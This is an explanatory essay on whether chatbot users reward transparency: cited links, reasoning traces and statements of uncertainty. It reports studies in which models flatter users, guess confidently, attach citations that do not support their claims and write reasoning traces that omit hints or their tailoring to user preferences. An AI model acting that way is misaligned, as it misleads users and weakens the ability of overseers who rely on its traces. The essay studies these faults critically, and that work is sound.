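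The gap between appeals to authority (31.9% of answers) and written links (1.33%) also needs care, because the records could be missing many links that users saw. Perplexity is a search chatbot known for listing its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers here contain a written web address. It stores sources in separate fields, which the export sometimes left empty, and the ChatGPT and Gemini exports had no such fields. The count of appeals to authority is probably too high, since a human reviewer agreed with only about two-thirds of a sample of roughly 20. Correcting for that alone would reduce the ratio of appeals to links from 24:1 to about 16:1. Nobody can correct for the missing links, so the records are poor evidence of how rarely chatbots offer sources.

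The 28.7% is approximate too. The same reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels, but only 81% of its accepting labels, so the model may have mislabeled some scrutiny as acceptance.

### Can a few people check for everyone?

Even if few users open sources, those who do may protect the rest. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US court case, lawyers submitted rulings that a chatbot had invented. The rulings had names and citations, so the other side could look for them and find that they didn't exist. The court sanctioned the lawyers, and the publicity warned many people who had never checked a citation.

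How well this works depends on how many people receive the same error. If *n* people see it and each has a probability *p* of catching it, independently of the others, then

*chance that someone catches it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose that 1% of readers open the source and a tenth of those notice that it doesn't support the claim, so each reader has a 0.1% chance of catching the error. If 1,000 people read the claim, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them catches it, and with 5,000 people the chance is over 99%. Relying on a few readers to check therefore works better for an encyclopedia or a newspaper, where everyone reads the same page, than for a chatbot. A patient who asks about her own drug, back and kidneys may be the only person who ever sees the answer. Other people's checks help her only if they expose a general fault, such as a tendency to overlook kidney disease, and the developer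 then fixes it. That requires someone to report the error, and most people who catch a chatbot in a mistake probably don't.

Researchers can find general faults more reliably than individual users because they check many answers at once. Ouyang and Narechania scored the quality of 1,517 references out of 20. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48, while Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.65. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) analysed every link in chatbots' answers about the news and found that the chatbots cited sources least often in Hindi, where they were also less accurate. A Hindi speaker could not have discovered this by opening a single link. An audit by Hu and colleagues (2025), cited by Chapekis and colleagues, found that AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. Researchers can check a chatbot's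 sources even if few users click on them, but only if the chatbot shows them. Similarly, an expert who could spot a flaw in a raw reasoning trace can't do so if the developer shows everyone only a summary.

A link is also valuable because the user can open it when she needs to. Suppose the patient opens one link in a hundred, but saves a $30 consultation each time she does. The links are then worth an average of 30 cents each to her, although they would look useless in a click log. People may value the reasoning similarly. Most participants in *Interactive Reasoning* said they would want to double-check the reasoning if they were seeking advice for themselves in real life, although saying so takes no effort.

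These are good reasons to keep links and traces, but they give the developer little commercial incentive to do so. Someone who benefits from other people's checks doesn't need to pay for the feature or choose a product that has it, and may not notice if it is removed. When Agarwal and Sen's extension hid the overviews, including their citations, more than 95% of users either noticed no change or weren't sure, and they were as satisfied with Google as everyone else. They still had the ordinary search results, so they lost less than a chatbot user would if the links disappeared, but people can't switch products over a loss they haven't noticed.

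A developer that judges features by how many people use them will tend to remove the ones that only a few careful users want. The Google employee, for example, argued that the Gemini app was better with summaries because so few people read the thoughts, but agreed that programmers had a good case for getting the raw thoughts back.

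## Can users tell real evidence from the look of it?

Users can prefer a chatbot that displays links even if they never open them, and a developer who counts votes or subscriptions will notice that preference. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this preference in *Search Arena*, using a website of the same name. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots that search the web, and could vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

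### What the votes reward

Miroyan and colleagues turned the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from match results. Each chatbot gets one score, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that one beats the other, using the same curve that predicts how many people choose an assistant with explanations over one without. Equal scores give each chatbot a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%. They then added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the model. Each feature's coefficient is the amount an answer's score rises when it has one more unit of that feature than its rival.

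One unit does not mean one extra citation. The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which starts from a relative difference:

*(A's count − B's count) ÷ (A's count + B's count)*

Nine citations against three gives 0.5, and so does three against one. LMSYS then normalises this number but doesn't say how. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a typical gap between two answers. On that reading, an answer with one unit more citations than an otherwise equal rival wins 55.2% of the time (a coefficient of 0.209), and an answer one unit longer wins 58.3% of the time (0.334).

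For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had an AI model read the cited pages and label each citation as supporting the text, contradicting it, or irrelevant. A response with one unit more of supporting citations than its competitor had a 57.1% chance of winning (coefficient 0.285), compared with 56.8% for irrelevant citations (0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though they may have been too rare for the analysis to detect one.

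These numbers don't prove that voters value an irrelevant link as much as a supporting one. A typical gap may represent a different number of irrelevant links than supporting ones. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on nearly the right subject, and voters may have found them helpful. Longer answers also have room for more links, but in a first report on about 7,000 votes, Arena, which runs the site, found that citation count still mattered after accounting for length and the kinds of source. Voters evidently didn't penalize answers for links that failed to support the text, and they probably favored answers with more of them.

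An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. People who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. Still, the result suggests that many users can tell a bad citation from a good one when they check, although the click records show that they seldom do.

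Optimising for votes would therefore lead a developer to build a chatbot that gives long answers with plenty of links. A common way to train a chatbot on votes is to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This process does little to reward the chatbot for checking whether a page supports a sentence. Checking takes computing time, and sometimes it leads the chatbot to delete a link, which loses votes. In a conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues name Olmo 3, an open model family, as an example of a model trained with their data, although this doesn't show that the training made Olmo 3 favour long answers with many links. The votes also feed a public leaderboard, for which Arena (2026) had counted 183,043 votes on 19 models by late January.

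Leaderboard operators can correct for some of this. When LMSYS discounted length and formatting in its general chatbot ranking, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. Citations are harder to correct for, because counting links doesn't distinguish good ones from bad. Discounting all links would remove the reward for real evidence as well as for padding. Arena would have to check the links itself to reward only the real evidence.

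Voters do notice some differences in the quality of information, even without citations. Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search and hid the citations. Neither version had a significant lead over 544 comparisons, but people preferred the version that had searched on questions that asked for a specific fact.

### What the links support

Users reward citations without checking them, which matters because many don't support the claims they are attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested every citation in research reports that 14 models wrote using the web. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A hurried reader who clicks a link and glances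 at the page will usually see that it loads and is on topic, but may not notice whether it supports the claim.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. A user would reasonably expect a report based on 150 steps to be better supported than one based on two.

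Newer models have since replaced these, and such figures depend heavily on the test. Onweller and colleagues counted a link at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, so they may have checked some links against claims those links were not meant to support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that a checker that reads only the start of a source will report several times too many unsupported claims. On another benchmark, DRBench, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). No single rate describes AI citations in general, but even the better results leave some bad links in a long report.

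In the most recent large audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions like our patient's about ibuprofen to Google in September 2026. Google answered 96.4% of them with an AI Overview. An automatic checker found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could test. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from about 45% to 69%. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages.

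Agnoli and colleagues then had an AI model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose statements matched their sources were no more accurate or complete than the others, and overviews with no sources at all scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). On short, simple questions, grounding was very weakly linked to quality.

A user who opened every link in these overviews would learn whether Google had represented its sources fairly, but almost nothing about whether the advice was good. This weakens the idea that users could reward accuracy indirectly. If chatbots with well-supported citations were usually right, a user who couldn't judge medical advice could still pick the chatbot whose sources supported its claims, and developers would compete to be right.

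One explanation is that the model writes an answer from what it learned in training, then finds links to go with it. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test this, but other work makes it plausible. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A link can therefore support a statement without being its source. Conversely, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found many claims that rested on pages the chatbot had retrieved but never cited.

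### Reasoning that persuades

Readers have no source page to compare with a reasoning trace, or a summary of one, so they have to judge the reasoning by how it reads, even though a trace seems to solve that problem by showing how the model got to its answer.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a brief version of the model's reasoning, and another saw an extensive version.

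For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both had only ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct answers. Chen and colleagues told participants that the model didn't have this rating, so a sensible participant should overrule the model more often for these candidates.

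| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, private knowledge | Accuracy gained from private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups overruled the model more when they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning overruled it less than the others and gained less from what they knew. The patient knows that her kidney diagnosis was a laboratory error, but a fluent paragraph about kidneys could similarly make her more inclined to follow advice that doesn't apply to her.

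The last column slightly overstates the damage. It is the difference between accuracy in the two halves, and seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the model was usually wise. The gain was therefore smaller partly because accuracy started higher. The reasoning shown was also tidy. Chen and colleagues rewrote the model's raw trace, and the extensive version gave three lines of argument for the same recommendation. A raw trace, with its false starts and reversals, might have been less persuasive.

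The brief and extensive versions produced about the same agreement, which may be the most useful result for a developer. If people trust a short account as much as a long one, showing more of the reasoning reveals more to rivals without increasing trust.

The displayed text doesn't need to be related to the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, some participants saw five seconds of "thinking" generated by a separate prompt. One group read expressions of care for the user, and another read promises of expert guidance. The chatbot followed the same instructions for writing the advice in every group, including one that saw no thinking.

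People who saw the caring text rated the chatbot as warmer (4.71 out of 7, against 4.01 with no thinking) and more empathetic. People who saw the expert text rated it 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, against 61.7. One of them said the text affirmed that the chatbot's "information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although the chatbot hadn't consulted any sources.

Some participants weren't convinced. One complained that the answer was less empathetic and personal than the thinking had led them to expect, and others found the sympathy fake or patronising. Ratings of competence didn't differ significantly between the groups, nor did people's wish to use the chatbot again. The pause may also have raised trust, since several people took it as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. But a developer could gain the extra trust by adding a few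 sentences of thinking written for show, at far less risk than publishing a real trace.

### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

Even if a developer publishes the real trace, it could still mislead a careful reader if it isn't faithful to the model's reasoning. A standard test is to plant something that should influence the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

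Those models are old now, and people increasingly let AI systems read their email and files, where hints can come from anywhere. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models in this setting. In one scenario, the model discusses a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and can learn from a clue which side the user favours. The clue appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's files. It may be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model must infer them.

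Gema and colleagues then counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, among answers that sided with the user. For every model, the trace recorded this less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with gaps from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference. Across all the cases with a clue, Gema and colleagues also counted how often the answer followed the clue but the trace recorded no decision to tailor it. For every model, this happened more often when the clue came through a tool than in the user's message, and telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 percentage points. If the patient's chatbot can read her inbox, and her emails show a fondness for herbal remedies, its advice might favor them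 without any sign of this in the trace.

An answer can also match a user's views by coincidence, in which case there is no influence for the trace to show. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping cases where the model already took a firm position without the clue, but they couldn't eliminate it, so the absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. They also used an AI model to read the traces, and a second AI judge gave somewhat different rates but the same overall pattern.

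A different kind of test asks which parts of a trace matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small Qwen models after each step of a maths problem and let them finish 50 times from that point. If a step makes the model much more likely to reach its final answer, the step was important:

*importance of a step = chance of reaching the answer with the step − chance without it*

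In one trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two sentences look equally promising. The first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign. Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a judge for the task brought it close to that limit when the model's final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. Ordinary readers haven't had such training and would probably do no better than the untrained judges.

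A step that scores zero may still contribute to the answer. When the model starts again from an earlier point, it can reach the same idea in other words, so a step that it would nearly always write in some form scores zero. The test shows which steps were turning points, but a reader may also want to know about the routine ones.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that reasoning traces explain answers at all. He argues that the text may help a model reach the right answer without meaning what it appears to mean. In a 2025 experiment, he and his colleagues trained small models to solve mazes using traces taken from other mazes. The models did about as well as those trained on the correct traces, and sometimes better. If mismatched traces can help as much as correct ones, a trace that looks sensible is weak evidence that the model reasoned well.

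His models were far smaller than commercial ones and solved only mazes, so the result shows what is possible more than what usually happens in a chatbot. Du and colleagues' example also counts against the strongest version of his view, since finding the wrong sign had the effect it appeared to have. They cite earlier studies in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed the reasoning to get the answer. That would make traces most informative on hard problems, which the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. Whether a patient can take an ordinary drug is probably not a hard problem for a current model, so it may not need the trace to reach its answer.

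Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine more than the text it writes. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's internal activity from before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would use a planted hint. Their predictions were as accurate as those of an AI monitor that read the whole reasoning trace. Users who want to know what influenced an answer might therefore learn more from an outside researcher with access to the weights than from a longer trace.

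### Interfaces that help people check

Evidence on the screen can still be useful. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations, sources and inconsistencies in answers to factual questions (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Explanations made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues summarise the result by saying that sources still supported reliance on correct answers.

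This seems to conflict with Search Arena, where people rewarded links regardless of what the linked pages said. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues asked people to get the answer right, which gave them a reason to use the sources, while Search Arena voters only had to pick the answer that looked better. Product ratings and thumbs-up buttons are more like Search Arena's votes, so developers may be collecting the kind of feedback in which sources help users least.

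Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This cue is useful because readers can notice it without clicking anything or knowing the subject. But a summary of the trace may remove the contradiction. Developers could help users by having the summary point out where the model changed its conclusion, though this would make the product seem less certain.

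Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a more ambitious tool, PaperTrail, for researchers who question an AI about scientific papers. It splits the AI's answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them up. It then marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with PaperTrail and, for comparison, with an interface that had ordinary citations.

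With PaperTrail, the researchers trusted the AI significantly less, but they didn't edit its text significantly more, as measured by the number of characters changed. They were short of time, checking was tiring, and the extra markings cluttered the screen. Character counts are a crude measure, because replacing one false number can matter more than rewriting a paragraph, and a study of 26 people could miss a modest effect. Still, these were experts working in their own field, with the unsupported claims marked for them, so we'd expect less scrutiny from someone asking about back pain on a phone.

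*Neural Transparency* (2025), a study from MIT, showed people a model's internal activity instead of its words. People designing a personal chatbot could see how strongly their instructions activated traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They needed the help, because they misjudged most of the traits. They liked the display and it increased their trust, but it didn't change how they revised their designs. PaperTrail lowered trust instead, but it didn't clearly change what people did either.

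Designs that encourage caution are also hard to sell. An interface like PaperTrail costs more to run than a row of links, takes up more of the screen and leaves customers with a lower opinion of the product. Users would probably prefer a rival that just adds more links.

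## Do users reward a system that says it is unsure?

A statement of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", takes up little space, and users can see it without clicking. It also gives rivals almost nothing to copy. If users reward it, it should be one of the easiest kinds of transparency for them to get.

### Honest doubt and habitual hedging

Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. The first ends every answer with "I may be mistaken, so please consult a professional." This doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong, because the warning appears on all of them. The second chatbot puts a warning on only 25 answers, and 15 of those (60%) are wrong. Only 5 of its other 75 answers (about 7%) are wrong. A patient asking about ibuprofen could use the second chatbot's warnings to decide when to call a pharmacist.

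Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. To measure this, they usually sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

*expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)*

A perfect score is zero, but the first chatbot could score zero by attaching "80% sure" to every answer. To express doubt honestly, a model must therefore also give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, which researchers call discrimination.

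Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Users therefore get too little warning on hard questions, where they most need it. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates, so calibration may improve.

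Ordinary answers already hedge often. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 62% of answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, contained uncertain wording. Some of this wording may have been mere politeness. But if most answers contain a "may" or a "possibly", readers can't use those words to tell which answers are doubtful.

### How people react to uncertain wording

In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but they got more questions right. This seems to be because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some.

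Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Perhaps people took them to mean that medical science was unsettled, and assumed the engine was still giving the best answer available. Developers face a tradeoff, because the wording that helped users most also clearly lowered their opinion of the product.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

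| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

A developer that replaced "pretty sure" with "quite sure" might greatly increase users' reliance on the model without making it more accurate. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. People relied on answers phrased with "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, although the phrase expresses no particular confidence, so a model that leaves out its doubts will probably seem fairly sure.

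Models often contain better information about their reliability than their answers convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared estimates of whether an answer was right based on a model's internal probabilities with estimates from people who had read the answer and the model's explanation. The people's estimates had a much higher calibration error, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

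Steyvers and colleagues then rewrote the explanations so their wording matched the model's internal confidence. People made more accurate estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but the result suggests developers could show users more accurately how confident a model is without first improving the model's knowledge.

Uncertain wording seems to matter much less in everyday conversations. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer contained uncertain wording, the ratio of users who checked the answer to users who accepted it was 10% higher, after accounting for topic, length and model. If 20 people checked an answer without such wording for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would check an uncertain answer for every 100 who accepted it. The ratio of challenges to acceptances rose by only 4%.

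In conversations about technical help, users checked answers 8% more but challenged them 14% less when the wording was uncertain. A programmer who reads that a fix "may not work on older versions" might ask which versions instead of objecting later. These are correlations, and chatbots may hedge most on subjects that people would question anyway. But the contrast with the experiments makes sense, because Kim and Zhou put the doubt in the first few words, while a real chatbot may put it in the fourth paragraph, where users have learned to skip it.

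Users seem to like refusals less. When people were looking for information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was nearly three times as high after the chatbot declined all or part of a request, and the ratio of checks to acceptances was 1.8 times as high. Biswas and Lin count all refusals together, including those made for safety reasons, so some of these users were probably objecting to a rule rather than to an "I don't know".

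### Confident and flattering answers

Most of the evidence suggests that users don't prefer chatbots that express uncertainty, although a user might trust a hesitant answer less and still prefer the chatbot that gave it, as some patients prefer a doctor who admits what she doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues also examined collections of human preferences that developers use to train chatbots, and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty. Training on such preferences would teach a model to sound sure, much as training on Search Arena's votes would teach it to add links.

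People also like being told that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss interpersonal conflicts, including some from their own lives, with an AI that either took their side or didn't. People whose AI took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

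Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar preference in politics (*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, 2025). Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If a developer had asked these participants which chatbot was more honest, they might well have chosen the agreeable one.

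Both studies compare agreement with disagreement, not confidence with doubt, and a chatbot can agree hesitantly or disagree confidently. The two comparisons overlap when the user already has a view. If the patient is convinced that ibuprofen is harmless, a chatbot that honestly says it isn't sure is also failing to agree with her.

Training on user ratings can build this preference into a product. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they know whether it was right.

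### Why guessing pays

Standard tests of AI models reward confidence too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace some false statements to early training, when a model can't always distinguish them from facts. They argue that the problem persists because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student in an exam, can score higher by guessing.

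A model with a 30% chance of being right then expects 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from declining, so it should always guess. The result changes if wrong answers lose points:

*expected score from guessing = chance of being right − penalty × chance of being wrong*

With a penalty of 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.3 − 2.1, or −1.8, and the model does better to decline. In general, guessing pays only when

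*chance of being right > penalty ÷ (1 + penalty)*

which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues want the people who run the main benchmarks to change their scoring along these lines. They think that adding separate tests for hallucination (a model's confident false statements) won't be enough while the tests that dominate the leaderboards still reward guessing.

Which of the two tests better reflects what a user wants depends partly on how much a mistake would harm her. She can reasonably want a chatbot to guess the year ibuprofen went on sale. But if she asks the same chatbot about taking ibuprofen with kidney disease, a wrong answer might do 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, so she should want it to decline unless it is at least 98% sure.

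But users can only mark down the errors they notice. The score a user perceives is closer to

*chance of being right − penalty × chance of being wrong × share of errors noticed*

Suppose a wrong answer loses the patient 3 points, but she notices only one error in ten. The 30% guess then seems to earn 0.3 − 0.21, or 0.09 points. That looks slightly better than an "I don't know", which she notices every time. She would be grading by the first test, even though the second reflects her actual results, and the guess loses her 1.8 points on average.

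Users don't necessarily notice mistakes more readily when the stakes are higher. Programmers soon notice even a trivial mistake if it stops their code from running, but a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect the decline with a chatbot's advice. If this reasoning is right, programmers will push harder than patients for models that admit doubt, and the pressure will be weakest in some of the areas where users most need it.

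Neither scoring rule gives credit for a guess that the chatbot clearly marks as doubtful, though the patient might like that answer best. She would know from it what to ask the pharmacist about. Kim's experiment suggests that people can make good use of such answers, at least when the chatbot states its doubt before the guess.

### Models that guess and models that decline

The leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent benchmarking firm, puts 3,000 factual questions to each model. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

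*hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)*

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed wrongly on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

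These percentages don't measure how often a model is wrong overall. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its rate isn't especially low. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It must therefore be wrong about 12% of the time, which is over half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

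The published figures are enough to work out roughly how four models would do with a harsher penalty:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 |

If each error loses a model 1 point, Fable 5.2 leads easily because it answers many more questions correctly. With a 3-point penalty, it is about level with the two Gemini models. With a 10-point penalty, it would score −41 and Argon 28. Someone who wants help with a pub quiz should choose Fable 5.2 even though it guesses more, while someone with a question about drug safety might be better off with Argon. This assumes the model has to answer from memory. Chatbots can often search the web, so these error rates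 don't carry over directly to everyday use.

The rate depends on the effort setting as well as the model. Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium. Few users would expect that choosing the higher setting for an important question might give them a model that is more likely to guess.

Google's recent models suggest that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess. Gemini 3 Pro led the first AA-Omniscience ranking in November 2025 because of its accuracy, although it hallucinated often (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), and Argon's was lower still.

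Argon's caution may have lowered its share of correct answers. On an older set of questions, it got 50% right, compared with 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Because the test takes off a point for each error, Argon and GPT-6 Astra still finished almost level, at 42 and 43. Argon would have been 13 points behind if the test had counted only right answers, and ahead by about 28 to 6 if it had taken off 3 points for each error.

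Google may have been responding to the test itself, because the results feed into a widely quoted ranking. In Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5% (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). This weighting doesn't favour wild guesses, even though accuracy counts for more. A model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest earns 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. If it instead guesses on the other half with a 30% chance of success, it earns 6.5 points, all for accuracy.

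This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because the penalty is part of a main ranking instead of a separate test, but it applies to only a small part of that ranking. HLE-Diamond, another test in the index, only marks answers right or wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the index despite its 59% hallucination rate.

### Has less guessing won customers?

None of the published work discussed here shows that users have switched to a model because it guesses less. There has been little chance to observe this with Argon and Carbon, because Google first released both only to selected users, so most people who wanted a more cautious model couldn't immediately switch to either. The two models also differ from their rivals in price, speed and coding ability, any of which could explain a change in usage.

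Voting on the chatbot-ranking site Arena suggests that a model can often decline to guess, as Gemini 4 Argon does, and still win votes. In late November 2026, Argon and two other Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, took the top three places in Arena's text ranking, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. But the margins are small. Carbon had 1,528 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 1,509 when it came out in September. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 19-point gap means that Carbon would win about 53% of direct comparisons. Voters may also seldom ask the kind of obscure question that makes Argon decline, in which case its caution would hardly affect the result.

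Developers don't lead their marketing with it either. The one-line description at the top of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) mentions coding, business knowledge work and cyber defence. The one for OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions professional outputs, coding, computer use and lower cost. Such a line has room for only a few selling points, and Google left out one on which Argon beat every other leading model. Google does promote reliability to some business customers. A Google Cloud article by Morange profiles a Google scientist who works on hallucination, and the page also invites readers to try Gemini Enterprise.

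Journalists show more interest. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), in Tom's Hardware, called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", although Artificial Analysis had ranked it second to Argon the week before. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in the French trade magazine LeMagIT, listed a large drop in hallucinations among the model's strengths, but judged that an 83% price rise and cybersecurity worries overshadowed these.

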